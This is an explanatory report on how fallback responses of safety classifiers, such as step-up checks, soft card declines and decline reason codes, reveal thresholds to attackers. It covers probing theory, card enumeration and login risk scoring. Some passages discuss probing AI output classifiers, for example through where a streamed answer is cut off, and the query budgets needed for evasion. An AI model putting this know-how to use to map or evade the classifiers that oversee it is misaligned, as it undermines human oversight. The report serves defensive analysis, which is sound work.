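# How fallback responses of safety classifiers reveal their thresholds to attackers

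## What a fallback response tells an attacker

A safety classifier is an automated system that judges whether a request or an output is harmful. It runs separately from the system that does the main work, such as the software that moves money at a payment company or the model that writes answers at an AI company. Banks, websites, email services and social networks all depend on these classifiers, and anyone who wants to get past one has a reason to learn where its limits are.

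Many of these systems have fallbacks, which are responses other than simply allowing or blocking a request. A system may ask for a code from the user's phone, permit another try, give part of an answer, or pass the request to a weaker system. Operators add fallbacks to help honest users, but attackers see them too. A fallback that appears only when a request looks doubtful suggests that the request was close to the threshold. Probing means sending requests to learn from the responses where that threshold lies. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, use the word similarly, for attacks in which someone queries a classifier and collects its answers.

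### From a score to a response

Most classifiers give each request a numerical score. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, documentation from a large payments company, describes a fraud model that uses hundreds of risk factors to score each payment from 0 to 99. A threshold is a score at which the system changes its response. Stripe's default thresholds are 65 for elevated risk and 75 for high risk. Unless the merchant changes the settings, Stripe allows elevated-risk payments and blocks high-risk ones. Merchants can also write rules that lead to one of four actions: allow the payment, block it, send it to a human reviewer, or request 3-D Secure, a procedure in which the buyer's bank asks the buyer for proof of identity. Stripe's *Payment fraud detection* mentions combining these actions by blocking payments above one score and requesting 3-D Secure for those within a range of scores.

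Other services work the same way on other scales. Google's *reCAPTCHA v3* documents a tool that scores website visitors from 0.0 (very likely a bot) to 1.0 (very likely a good visitor), and Google suggests a starting threshold of 0.5. For logins with low scores, it recommends a second proof of identity or confirmation by email. Both are step-up checks, extra proofs that a site demands only when a request looks risky.

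The decision boundary separates the inputs that a classifier allows from those it acts on. The threshold is a single point on the score scale, and the decision boundary is made up of all the possible inputs, such as payments, images or sentences, whose score is exactly at that point. Probing is difficult in large part because an attacker can choose inputs but not their scores.

A classifier can flag a harmless request (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative). *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a filter for indecent images that flags a picture of a puppy. Moving the threshold makes one error less common and the other more common. Stripe, for example, tells card issuers that blocking more transactions raises the false positive rate and lowers the chance of letting fraud through.

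Because honest users vastly outnumber dishonest ones, even a small false positive rate blocks many real customers. Suppose 1,000 of a million payments are fraudulent. A classifier that catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly stops 1% of the honest payments will stop 900 frauds and 9,990 honest purchases, so more than nine in ten of the payments it stops are honest. If the operator asks those customers for a code instead of refusing them, and 95% of the honest ones supply it, lost sales drop from 9,990 to about 500, and a thief without the cardholder's phone still can't complete the purchase. This is a strong commercial case for a middle response between approving a payment and refusing it.

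Spam filters adopted a middle category early on. SpamBayes, a filter that Barreno and colleagues studied, compares each message's score with two thresholds and labels the message spam, ham (legitimate mail) or unsure. The recipient sees the label but the sender normally does not, so a spammer learns little from the unsure label. An attacker can learn more from a payment page or a chatbot, because the person making the request also sees the response.

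### What can leak

The outcome is the most obvious thing a response reveals, but there are several others:

- A stated reason. "Wrong code" and "too many attempts" are both refusals, and the difference between them shows which rule the request ran into.
- A change in quality. An answer that is vaguer or less capable than usual suggests that a different system produced it.
- A delay. Human review takes longer than an automatic approval, and so does a second classifier, if it runs only on doubtful cases.
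- The point at which an answer stops. AI models produce text piece by piece. If a classifier reads along and cuts the text off, the last visible words show roughly where the score crossed the threshold.

How much an attacker can do with a fallback response depends on how detailed it is. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes attackers who obtain a classifier's confidence scores from those who obtain only its final decision, and treats the second case as more restrictive. Stripe and reCAPTCHA both give the score to the business and not to the customer, so by default an outside attacker sees only the decision. But a site can accidentally reveal a coarse version of the score by showing a mild warning at one score, a puzzle at another and a refusal at a third.

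### Counting the answers

Counting the possible responses gives a lower bound on how many probes an attacker needs to locate a threshold. Suppose the threshold could sit at any of 1,000 positions and each response is a plain yes or no. Then *n* responses can form 2^*n* different sequences. The attacker cannot distinguish two positions that produce the same sequence, so there must be at least as many sequences as positions. Nine responses allow only 512 sequences and ten allow 1,024, so no method can guarantee finding the position with fewer than ten responses.

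A yes/no answer carries at most 1 bit of information, and locating the threshold among 1,000 possible positions takes log₂ 1,000, or about 9.97 bits. If a system has three responses (allow, extra check, block), each response carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Six such responses can form only 729 sequences, too few to distinguish 1,000 positions, but seven can form 2,187, so the minimum number of answers an attacker needs falls from ten to seven.

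Those are maximum values, which a response reaches only if every outcome was equally likely beforehand. In ordinary traffic, most requests are allowed. If a system allows 98% of requests, checks 1.5% and blocks 0.5%, the average response carries about 0.16 bits, so a normal customer could shop for years without learning where the threshold is.

The count also leaves out the practical consequences for the attacker, which differ among the three responses. An attacker who gets an extra check learns that a block is near, usually without the penalties that follow a block.

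On a single scale, an attacker can find a threshold with close to the minimum possible number of answers. Dasgupta, in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, notes that finding a threshold among *m* points on a line takes only about log *m* well-chosen answers. This result comes from the study of active learning, in which a program chooses which examples to have labeled. Hino (2020), in *Active Learning*, compares chosen examples with random ones. To locate the threshold with an error of at most ε, the number of answers needed grows with log(1/ε) for chosen examples and with 1/ε for random ones. For an error of one in a thousand, chosen examples require about ten answers, while random examples require on the order of a thousand. Hino calls this an ideal situation without noise, and random errors in the answers raise the number needed.

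### Why real boundaries are harder to map

Almost all real classifiers depend on many inputs. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of more than 150,000 numbers. Stripe's model uses data from across its network of businesses, much of which a buyer can neither see nor change. With so many inputs, the classifier's boundary is a surface, and an attacker who finds one point on it learns little about the rest.

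Dasgupta shows that clever questioning can lose its advantage when the inputs lie on a circle instead of a line. In the example, the classifier treats all inputs alike except for those in one thin slice, which holds a fraction ε of them. The slice could be in any of 1/ε non-overlapping places, and a question about one place reveals only whether the slice is there. If ε is one in a thousand, an attacker has to ask about roughly 500 places to have an even chance of finding it. Boundaries that divide the same circle more evenly can still be found after a handful of answers. Adding a dimension therefore protects some boundaries far better than others, and an operator seldom knows which kind its classifier has.

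Text is harder to alter gradually than an image because words can't be changed by tiny amounts, and NIST notes that an altered text must still respect the meaning. Every attacker faces a similar constraint, since the altered request has to pass and still do its job. A spammer can always get a harmless message through a spam filter but gains nothing by it, and Barreno and colleagues point out that a disguised advertisement may sell less. Classifiers also change. Stripe's model learns from new purchase patterns and merchants' fraud reports, so what an attacker learned about it last month may no longer hold.

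Attackers don't need to estimate a classifier's whole boundary to evade it. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, 2010) notes that such estimation is hard in general, and proves that it is unnecessary for one family of classifiers. In this family, either the allowed or the forbidden inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two members stays inside the set. The fuller version, *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and Huang, 2010), shows that the number of queries needed to find a nearly optimal evading input grows only polynomially with the number of dimensions. Modern neural networks need not belong to this family, so the proof may not apply to them, but experiments offer more evidence. According to NIST, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade machine-learning classifiers,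 even when the attacker knows nothing about the model's design.

A program can easily send a thousand queries, which would be a lot for a person to send by hand. The figure comes from research settings, where a refusal usually has no consequences.

### Copying a model, and getting lucky

Two other problems resemble probing and call for different defences.

Model extraction is an attempt to copy a classifier's structure or parameters, or to build a working equivalent. NIST cites work showing that exact extraction is impossible and that even building a functionally equivalent copy is computationally prohibitive in general, although researchers have extracted parts of real models. An attacker who only probes for the threshold has a smaller aim and needs far less information. Extraction still matters as a first step, because an attacker with a good copy can study it without rate limits or the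 operator seeing.

In the other case, an attacker gets past the classifier once by luck. Every classifier has false negatives, and finding one doesn't reveal where the boundary is. Some attackers improve their odds with background knowledge. They may know what kind of data the classifier was trained on, or find that a disguise they developed against another model also works on this one. Either way, there is no long series of attempts for the operator to notice.

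Real attackers seem to put much of their effort into simple methods. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that collect passwords) whose fallback was to send pages it was uncertain about to human analysts. Among 4,600 such pages, the researchers identified 100 evasion attempts, which used fairly simple image alterations rather than the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature. One detector is weak evidence about attackers in general, but the case does show that a fallback can also help defenders by collecting evasion attempts for them to study.

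### Three levers and who pays for them

A defender can limit the attempts, blur the answers, or change what the user sees.

Limits on attempts begin with the rate limit, a cap on how many tries one account, card, address or other unit gets in a given time. At ten tries an hour, 1,000 queries take 100 hours. Spread over 100 accounts they take one hour, so the choice of unit matters as much as the number. Simple caps also treat every request alike, and Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this misses the main cost to an attacker. They distinguish flagged queries, the requests on which the classifier acted, from all the rest, and write the attacker's cost as

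cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

Here Q_total is the number of all queries and Q_flagged the number of flagged ones. The base cost c₀ of a query is tiny, but the additional cost c_flagged of a flagged one can be large, because a flag can slow down an account, suspend it or close it. If a flag adds 1,000 times the base cost and the classifier flags 10 queries out of 1,000, the total is 11,000 units, of which the flags account for 10,000. Attackers can replace closed accounts, but new ones cost money. Counting flags can also help the operator detect an attack. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on evasion, argues that even a few hundred bad queries are more than enough to alert a defender. An operator who treats extra checks as routine and never counts them gives attackers information without using the flags to detect them.

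Limits hurt honest people who mistype a password, share an internet address with a whole university, or have a legitimate reason to send thousands of requests. NIST warns that caps on queries can restrict good uses of AI models, and that motivated, well-resourced attackers can get around query limits meant to prevent model extraction.

Blurring means making responses less reliable as evidence of where the threshold lies, for instance by deciding some cases near it at random. Barreno and colleagues expect randomness to suit only a small number of situations. They write that it does not reduce the information available in principle but makes the attacker work harder to get it, and that it may make the classifier worse on ordinary data. An honest customer's payment might also fail on Monday and go through on Tuesday for no reason anyone can give. Stripe does alter the reported risk score on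 a small subset of payments, but it does so to measure how well its models perform. An operator can also add a safety margin by blocking some requests near the threshold that are probably harmless, which leaves the responses clear but makes them less useful to an attacker.

A defender can change what the user sees, either by making the error message vaguer or by hiding the decision altogether. Google advises websites to act behind the scenes instead of blocking traffic, and suggests that a social network limit unanswered friend requests from abusive users and send risky comments to moderation. Email providers have cut off signals that told spammers whether a message had arrived, such as bounce notices and images that load from the sender's server. Barreno and colleagues even suggest false feedback in some settings, but concede that no defender can remove every feedback channel. These measures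 also deprive honest users of an explanation, so they may not know to resend a lost message or be able to correct a mistake that left their comment waiting for moderation.

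## Card payments: attempt limits, decline reasons and soft declines

When someone pays by card on a website, any of four companies can refuse the payment. The merchant runs the payment page and chooses which card details to ask for. A processor, or payment gateway, forwards the request and can apply its own filters. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard links processors with thousands of banks. The issuer, the bank that supplied the card, holds the customer's balance and address and makes the final decision. Ali, Arief and colleagues (2017) describe this process in *Does The Online Card Payment Landscape Unwittingly Facilitate Fraud?*, a study of how well popular websites protect card details against guessing.

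Thieves can use payment pages to check card details, and each company's answer discloses something different. The merchant's page shows which details it checks. A processor may refuse a request because of the internet address it came from. If the network intervenes, it has probably noticed a pattern across merchants. The issuer's answer is the most informative, since the issuer can compare the details with its own records and give a reason for declining, such as an expired card or a wrong security code. An approval confirms every detail that the issuer checked.

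### Why issuers give reasons

Visa requires issuers to attach a descriptive code to each refusal. According to Kalixa's *Visa System Integrity Fees*, documentation from a payment processor, the codes help merchants decide whether to try again and spare issuers repeated requests that they will never approve. They fall into four categories:

| Category | Meaning | Examples | Can the merchant retry? |
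|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The issuer will never approve the payment | Closed account, stolen card, no such card number | No |
| 2 | The issuer can't approve it now | Too little money, spending limit reached, issuer's system down | Up to 20 times in 30 days |
| 3 | Some of the data needs attention | Expired card, wrong security code, further authentication required | Up to 20 times in 30 days, after checking the data |
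| 4 | No specific code fits | Generic refusals | Up to 20 times in 30 days |

A merchant that received only the word "declined" would have to treat all these cases alike. A gym that charges monthly and knows the reason can try again after payday if a member's account is short of money, or ask for the new card if the old one has expired, and it should stop if the card has been stolen. Without reasons, the gym either gives up on payments it could have collected or keeps retrying cards that will never work. Those retries also make fraud harder to spot, because a long run of failures on one card could come from a thief guessing or from a gym that doesn't know the account has closed.

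The networks have been pushing issuers to use more specific codes. Visa tells issuers to use generic codes only when no other code applies. Mastercard introduced new code values in June 2025 to track closed accounts and accounts that customers have not yet activated, according to *Card Network Mandates*, documentation from the processor Galileo.

This detail goes to the merchant, who can show the customer much less. A shop may receive the code for a stolen card and display only "Payment declined, please use another card." That hides the reason from a thief at the payment page, but also from an honest customer. It fails if the merchant is the fraudster, who could read the issuers' reasons directly. Visa's *Five Forces Reshaping Payment Security in 2025* (2025) describes scam merchants that pass basic compliance checks and stay active despite unusually high rates of declined payments.

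### Soft declines

Visa's third category includes a Europe-only code that means the issuer wants further authentication from the customer. This is a soft decline, so the payment may succeed if the customer completes another check. The merchant sends the customer through 3-D Secure, where the bank might ask for a code from the customer's phone, and then submits the payment again. Websites that challenge an unusual login similarly let the user continue after passing another check.

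Ali and colleagues cite 2014 figures from the payment company Adyen, in which up to 43% of customers in the United States and 55% in China abandoned their purchase at the extra step, the 3-D Secure screen. Even at the Chinese rate, 45% of customers finished paying, so a soft decline still saves sales that a merchant could lose to a flat refusal.

An attacker who receives a soft decline learns that the card is probably live and that the issuer has not ruled the payment out. The attacker learns less about the issuer's risk threshold, because EU law requires the extra check for many online payments whether or not they look risky. The soft decline's usefulness to the attacker depends on how strong that check is. Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025) notes that criminals remain interested in scams that get round one-time passcodes, for example through fake messages about a parcel delivery. If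 a customer reads out a code to a scam caller, the caller can pass the check even if the bank has hidden its threshold well.

### Limits and fees for retries

Visa charges a fee for each retry that breaks its rules. *Changes to Visa system integrity fees* (2026), a notice to merchants from the processor Checkout.com, announced that the fee would rise from $0.15 to $0.25 on 25 April 2026 for payments between regions in Asia-Pacific, Europe, Canada, the United Arab Emirates and the United States.

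The reason for a refusal determines when Visa starts charging the fee. After a Category 1 refusal, Visa charges it on every retry. After a Category 2 refusal, Visa charges it from the 21st retry in 30 days. For Category 3, which includes wrong card details, Visa also keeps a count for the merchant as a whole. Once a merchant has more than 25,000 such refusals of online and other remote payments in 30 days, Visa charges the fee on every subsequent transaction.

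The merchant, not the person typing in card numbers, pays a fee like this, so it does not directly raise the attacker's cost per flagged query in the formula of Debenedetti and colleagues. It deters a fraudster only by giving the merchant a reason to limit attempts. It has a more direct effect on honest merchants that retry too much, such as a subscription company that would otherwise try to charge an empty account every day. By contrast, an AI provider that bills for refused requests charges the person who sent them.

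### What the guessing study found

Ali and colleagues began with 400 of the most visited commercial websites and could assess 389 of them. Of these, 47 used 3-D Secure, and the researchers found those sites safe from the kind of guessing they studied. The other 342 differed in what they asked for:

- 26 sites accepted a card number and expiry date.
- 291 sites also asked for the three-digit security code on the back of the card.
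- 25 sites asked for the security code and the cardholder's address.

All the sites could ask for a name, but the researchers found none that checked it.

Attempt limits also varied. Of the 342 sites, 276 allowed between 6 and 10 tries, 27 allowed five or fewer, and 33 allowed between 11 and 50. Six had no limit, including one of the ten most popular sites in the sample. Most merchants reviewing their own limits would have seen little reason to worry, since ten tries at a three-digit code succeed at most 1% of the time.

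The attempts succeeded once the researchers spread them over many sites. They tested seven of their own Visa cards and recovered the missing details of all seven. Visa's network did not limit guesses at the security code during more than 11,000 attempts. The researchers estimated that an attacker could obtain the correct details in as little as four seconds. To show how a thief could use them, they set up a money transfer with one card's details, and a contact in India collected the cash 27 minutes after they began.

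Mastercard's network, in contrast, detected the guessing after fewer than ten attempts, even when they were spread across several websites. The result for Visa cards did not depend on which bank had issued them, which suggests that the difference came from the networks. Seven cards is a small sample, but a single unchecked run of thousands of attempts is enough to show that nobody was enforcing a central limit. The study describes Visa's network as it was about a decade ago, and Visa has since built systems to detect this activity.

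After the experiments, the researchers notified Visa and 36 of the largest affected sites. People at ten of the sites replied, and eight sites never responded. Four weeks later, eight of the 36 had changed their settings. Two added an address check, and two made customers wait longer after repeated errors. One of the ten most visited sites replaced unlimited attempts with a cap of 100 per card in 24 hours, and another site cut its cap from 50 to 10 per internet address. The last two added CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to stop automated programs. After the researchers told them more about the attacks, both sites replaced the CAPTCHAs with a cap of five attempts per internet address in 24 hours.

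These changes vary in value. A cap of 100 attempts a day still lets an attacker try a tenth of the possible three-digit codes each day. A cap per internet address does not limit attempts on the same card from other addresses. Ali and colleagues think the added address checks may be harmful, because a site that checks another detail can also confirm it to a thief. A merchant that adds a field to protect itself may therefore make everyone else less secure.

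### Counting per site and counting per card

The study's main lesson can be put as a short calculation. Suppose a secret has *M* possible values, each of *N* sites allows *k* attempts, and nobody adds up the attempts across sites. The attacker has *N* × *k* attempts in total. If no attempt repeats an earlier one, then

chance of success = (*N* × *k*) / *M*, up to a maximum of 1

An attacker with ten attempts at a three-digit code on one site has a 10/1,000, or 1%, chance of guessing it. The 276 sites with limits between 6 and 10 together allowed at least 1,656 attempts, more than the 1,000 possible codes, though no site would have had more than ten failures.

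If one party counts every attempt on a card and stops them after *K*, the chance of guessing the code is *K*/*M*, however many sites the thief uses. A block after nine attempts, in line with what the researchers saw from Mastercard, would give a thief a 0.9% chance of guessing a three-digit code.

A careful merchant can therefore do very little alone. The 336 vulnerable sites that had limits allowed more than 2,000 attempts between them, and a site that cut its limit from ten to five would have removed only five of those. The merchant would lose sales, and any benefit would go mostly to other merchants' customers. This may partly explain why 28 of the 36 sites changed nothing, although the researchers did not establish the reason.

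Ali and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is for all merchants to ask for the same details. By their figures, differences between sites cut the number of attempts an attacker needed by a factor of more than 50, so uniform checks would make guessing far slower. But merchants choose their own fields for commercial reasons, and getting hundreds of thousands of them to agree would be hard. The second is for a network or a processor to track every attempt on each card. A processor can do this only for its own merchants, so it would miss attempts made at shops that use another processor.

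With 3-D Secure, the issuer handles the authentication, so it can count every attempt on its card, whichever site the attempt comes from. It can also monitor how often and how much the customer spends, and ask for more proof when something looks unusual. Only 12% of the sites Ali and colleagues surveyed used 3-D Secure, and they point out that guessing would remain possible as long as enough sites did not use it.

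Central counting can also block honest cardholders. Someone who saves the wrong expiry date in a browser may fail at several shops in an afternoon and find the card blocked everywhere. A stranger who knows the card number could deliberately use up the permitted attempts and cause the same block. A separate limit for each site confines each block to one shop.

### The EU rule on failed authentication

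EU Delegated Regulation 2018/389 sets technical standards for strong customer authentication, which requires at least two of three elements: something the customer knows, something the customer has, and something the customer is, such as a fingerprint. Article 4(3) of the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, contains two rules relevant to probing. When remote authentication fails, it must not be possible to identify which element was incorrect. The payment service provider must also block the action, temporarily or permanently, after at most five consecutive failures within a given period, whose length the paragraph does not specify.

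The first rule matters because an attacker who learns which secret was wrong can guess each one separately. If a check uses two secrets with 1,000 possible values each, guessing them together could take up to 1,000 × 1,000, or one million, attempts, while guessing them separately takes at most 2,000 in total. The European Banking Authority (EBA) interprets the rule strictly and says providers should give no indication of which element was wrong. This causes honest customers some inconvenience, since a person who mistypes a password may suspect the phone code and have to enter both again.

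How much protection the cap gives depends on the length of the secret. Five guesses at a random six-digit code have a five in a million chance of success. In answer to a question about shorter codes, the EBA said that the regulation sets no minimum length and that even a three-digit code could comply if it resists forgery, but that a correct guess becomes more likely with 1,000 combinations and five permitted failures. The chance is 0.5% for one account. An attacker who makes five guesses on each of 1,000 accounts can expect about five correct guesses without exceeding the limit on any account. Detecting this requires a second count of failures across accounts, even if the count for each account is fully centralized.

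Barclaycard, a British card issuer, gives customers four more attempts after they enter a wrong code, according to *What happens if I fail authentication?* After five failures, it blocks the account and the customer has to telephone to restore it.

The ban on identifying the wrong element and Visa's demand for specific decline reasons mostly concern different information, so they conflict less than they seem to. A letter from DigitalEurope (2018), a technology trade association, quotes the EBA's view that the card number, expiry date and security code printed on a card do not count as something only the user knows. On that reading, an issuer that reports a wrong security code has not identified a wrong element of strong customer authentication. A soft decline moves the customer from a system in which issuers give detailed reasons for declining card details to an extra check in which the bank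 must say little and stop after five failures.

### Visa's monitoring of mass testing

Enumeration is Visa's term for automated, large-scale testing of card details through online purchases. In its Spring 2025 report, Visa estimated that enumeration led to about $1.1 billion in later fraud in one year. It recorded hundreds of millions of suspected attack transactions between July and December 2024, 22% more than in the previous six months. The number of cards involved rose by 8%, so the average number of attempts per card grew by about 13%.

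Visa now looks for these attacks across its network with its Visa Account Attack Intelligence system. The company can notify the affected merchants and their banks and help block the worst attacks. Before it blocks anything, staff assess the likely effect on legitimate customers. Visa's targeted blocks against enumeration and other threats stopped 134.3 million transactions in the second half of 2024.

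The problem that Ali and colleagues described persists. Visa's Fall 2025 report, on the first half of that year, describes enumeration spread across merchants around the world at rates too low to reach each merchant's limit. Visa responds by using machine-learning models to search for patterns across its entire network. In its *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026), Visa argues that centralized visibility lets it find coordinated attacks in a way "no single institution can achieve alone." Visa sells security services and so has an interest in making this claim, but the guessing study by Ali and colleagues independently supports it.

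Visa has also given merchants a financial reason to act against enumeration. Visa (2024) announced that its Acquirer Monitoring Program, which monitors fraud and disputes, would also cover enumeration. An acquirer is the bank or company that handles card payments for a merchant. According to a Visa fact sheet (2025), the monthly thresholds for merchants are at least 300,000 enumerated transactions and an enumeration rate of at least 20% of all approval requests. Both counts include approved and declined transactions. Solidgate, a payment processor, says that Visa uses its own detection system to identify enumerated transactions and that penalties can include fees or closure of the merchant's account.

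Visa gave companies an advisory period from April to September 2025 to prepare. *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program*, another notice from Checkout.com, lists a fee of $8 for each dispute or transaction reported as fraud when a merchant is above the enumeration threshold. The fee applies after more than one breach in 12 months. The attacker again pays nothing directly, and the merchant may be a victim of the attack. Still, $8 is 32 times the highest retry fee, so a merchant that has ignored mass testing on its site now has a strong reason to stop it.

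These thresholds work best against attacks concentrated on one merchant. A shop with a million requests a month, of which 300,000 are enumeration, meets both. A shop with ten million requests would need two million enumerated ones to reach 20%, and a small shop may never receive 300,000 requests in total. Visa therefore relies on its network-wide detection to catch card testing spread thinly across merchants, because the programme doesn't penalise most merchants for their small share of it.

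Visa's later figures suggest that this detection is working. Between July and December 2025, the company blocked 13% more unique enumeration attacks, and losses tied to enumeration fell 16% from a year earlier. For the next six months, Visa (2026) reported in a press release of 18 November 2026 that enumeration volume rose 35% and losses fell 21.4% from a year earlier. Visa also blocked three times as many enumeration transactions as in the preceding half-year. If the volume and loss figures cover the same activity, losses per unit of enumeration fell by about 42%.

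All of these numbers come from Visa, which also decides what counts as enumeration. Visa compares volume with the previous year but blocked transactions with the previous half-year, so it is hard to tell how much of the extra blocking reflects extra attacks. Criminals may also have moved to scams. Visa identified more than $1.4 billion in potential scam fraud in the first half of 2026, up 40% in six months, and warns that attackers turn to deceiving people as technical defences improve. *AI automates attacks against third-party payment providers* (2026), an account of the same figures in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, concludes that AI has made existing detection methods inadequate. Visa reports that criminals use AI to test payment controls, but the fall in enumeration losses is evidence against such a broad conclusion.

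There is also a long delay between testing a card and using it. Visa studied card data recovered from two criminal marketplaces and linked 85–93% of the exposed accounts to enumeration attacks at least 12 months earlier. If that pattern is typical, much of the fall in losses in early 2026 came from Visa stopping attacks, or issuers securing cards, in 2025 or earlier. The threefold rise in blocking would mostly affect losses in 2027.

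## Account logins: extra checks triggered by a risk score

Someone with a stolen password already has everything most login pages require, whereas a card thief may have to guess missing details. Many people use one password on several sites, so criminals take passwords leaked from one site and try them automatically on others. Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at every login, protects against much of this, but few people turn it on. *Pump Up Password Security!* (Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2022) cites adoption rates of 2.5% on Twitter and about 4% on Facebook.

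Risk-based authentication is a compromise in which the site asks for a second proof of identity only when a login looks unusual. It protects people who never changed their security settings, and it usually doesn't ask them for the extra proof when they log in from home.

### From signals to a response

After the user enters a username and password, the site records signals such as the internet address (which gives an approximate location), the browser, the type of device and the time. It compares these with the account's earlier logins and calculates a risk score. The site accepts a low-risk login without further checks. A medium-risk login triggers a step-up check, such as a code sent by email, and the site may block a high-risk login. *Is This Really You?* (Wiefling, Lo Iacono and Dürmuth, 2020) notes that outright blocks are rare, because a wrongly suspected owner would have no way to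 log in.

Freeman and colleagues published an influential scoring formula in 2016, and Google, Amazon and LinkedIn appear to have used something similar:

score = p(x₁)/p(x₁ | user) × p(x₂)/p(x₂ | user) × … × p(user | attack)/p(user | login)

Each *x* is the value of one signal. p(x) is the share of all logins on the site with that value, and p(x | user) is the share of this user's own logins with it. The last fraction compares the account's chance of being a target with its share of all logins, so it is smaller for people who log in often.

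Suppose 30% of all logins use a certain browser and 90% of Ana's do. Using it multiplies her risk score by 0.30/0.90, or one third. Her internet provider accounts for 2% of all logins and 80% of hers, which multiplies the score by 0.02/0.80, or 0.025. A stranger then logs in to her account with the same browser but through another provider that also has 2% of all logins. Ana has never used that provider, so the system assigns it a probability of 0.1% for her, and the multiplier is 0.02/0.001, or 20. The stranger's score is 800 times Ana's, although only the provider differs.

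An outsider can't do this calculation without Ana's login history. The same browser and address can produce very different scores on two accounts, so finding the threshold on one account may reveal little about another.

### Eight services seen from outside

In their 2020 paper, Wiefling and colleagues examined Amazon, Facebook, GOG.com, Google, iCloud, LinkedIn, Steam and Twitch. They invented 28 people and opened 224 accounts. Over two to four weeks, they completed 20 browsing sessions as each person from a fixed internet address in Cologne, to give the services a record of normal use. They then changed the internet address, browser, language, time settings and screen size, alone and in every combination, and recorded how each service reacted.

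Five of the eight services asked for extra proof in at least some tests. The internet address seemed to matter most, and two of the services appeared to ignore the other four signals. Google sent an email alert for smaller changes and asked for extra proof for larger ones. The researchers warn that attackers could learn from detailed alerts. An attacker normally can't read a victim's alerts, but can open an account and study the alerts it receives, as the researchers did.

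Facebook seemed to protect only some accounts. That made its system harder to study, but it left other users without protection. An extra login check could also reveal that Facebook considered the account's owner important.

iCloud, Steam and Twitch never asked for extra proof. They might have had no risk-based authentication, relied on signals outside the test, or quietly alerted their staff, and the researchers could not tell which. Even for the other five services, they could only estimate how much each signal counted.

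The work was also slow. One login can change how a service scores the next, so the researchers used each account for only one or two tests in the main experiment. Before that they had to simulate more than 800 hours of browsing. About ten queries can locate a threshold on a simple scale if the queries don't change the system, but here they did.

The study found that Facebook's step-up check displayed the user's full phone number, so an intruder could have called the owner and talked them into reading out the code. This leak was unrelated to thresholds, and Facebook fixed it two days after the researchers reported it in September 2018.

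*Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited* (2023) describes a new test of Google, Amazon and Facebook. Several of the test cases rarely triggered a check, and Google's behaviour varied with how the researchers had created the account. An outsider's knowledge of these systems is therefore incomplete and may not apply to every account.

### How often honest users face a check

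Researchers need real login records to measure how many honest users a given threshold inconveniences, because tests from outside can't show this. Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono (2021), in *What's in Score for Website Users*, followed 780 users of a website for medical students for more than 1.8 years. They compared Freeman's formula with a simpler score that counts how many of a login's signals have appeared on the account before. In one version of the simple score, a tiny change in the threshold cut the share of well-informed attackers it stopped from 98% to 75%. A score based on a few yes-or-no matches can take only a few values, so a small shift in the threshold can let through every login with a particular score.

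The 2022 study by Wiefling and colleagues used a year of records from Telenor, a Norwegian telecommunications company, with 3.3 million users and 31.3 million login attempts. The researchers replayed the genuine logins at different thresholds and simulated attackers who all had the correct password. Naive attackers logged in from anywhere in the world. Targeted attackers imitated the victim's location, device and browser. For a typical user with 12 earlier logins, the trade-off looked like this:

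| Share of attacks above the threshold | Checks on honest users, if the attackers are naive | Checks on honest users, if the attackers are targeted |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | Every 2 logins | Every 1.5 logins |
| 99.5% | Every 4 logins | Every 2.4 logins |
| 99% | Every 6 logins | Every 4 logins |
| 98% | Every 12 logins | Every 6 logins |
| 90% | None | Every 12 logins |

Lowering the goal for checking targeted attacks from 99.9% to 99% lets ten times as many through unchecked. It also reduces the checks on an honest user from eight in 12 logins to three. Most sites can probably accept a modest goal, because 97% of the attacks that the researchers identified at Telenor came from a different country than the victim.

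People who seldom log in face the most checks, because their browsers and IP addresses are more likely to have changed since the last visit. When the system was set to catch 99% of targeted attacks, the average daily user had to pass a check at every fourth login, while people who logged in weekly or less faced one almost every time. Infrequent users may also be the least prepared for a check, since someone who returns after several months may have a new phone number.

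The records included 87 real account takeovers. The system could flag 68 of them while checking honest users about once in six logins. To flag 82, it had to check honest users at every login, which removes its advantage over two-factor authentication. Some intruders' logins resemble the owner's so closely that no threshold separates them.

The researchers also tried a threshold that changes with the length of a user's login history, because scores fall as the history grows. This led to fewer checks with similar protection. It may also hinder attackers, since one who probes a new account would learn the wrong threshold for an old one, but the study did not test this.

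### A check is only as strong as the weakest alternative

The Telenor percentages show how many simulated attacks would trigger a check, not how many attackers would pass it. Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues measured how many passed at Google in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (2019). Their data covered about 300,000 hijacking attempts by bots, 50,867 by phishers and 453 by attackers targeting a particular person. For comparison, they sampled 1.2 million checks shown mostly or entirely to genuine users.

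| Step-up check | Bots stopped | Phishers stopped | Targeted attackers stopped | Users who passed on an unfamiliar device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tap "Yes" on a phone | 100% | 99% | 90% | 38% |
| Enter a code from a text message | 100% | 96% | 76% | 62% |
| Enter a code sent to a backup email address | 100% | 92% | – | 5% |
| Name the recovery email address | 73% | 68% | 79%* | 66% |
| Name the recovery phone number | 100%* | 26% | 50%* | 65% |
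| Name the last login location | 100%* | 10% | – | 77% |

An asterisk marks a margin of error above 15 percentage points, and a dash means there were too few cases. The study counts attackers who gave up as stopped. The last column may include a few hijackers.

The question about the last login location was the easiest for users but nearly useless against phishing, because a fake login page can ask the victim for the answer. Security questions stopped 93% of phishers, but largely because victims couldn't remember their answers. Only 48% of users on unfamiliar devices passed the security questions.

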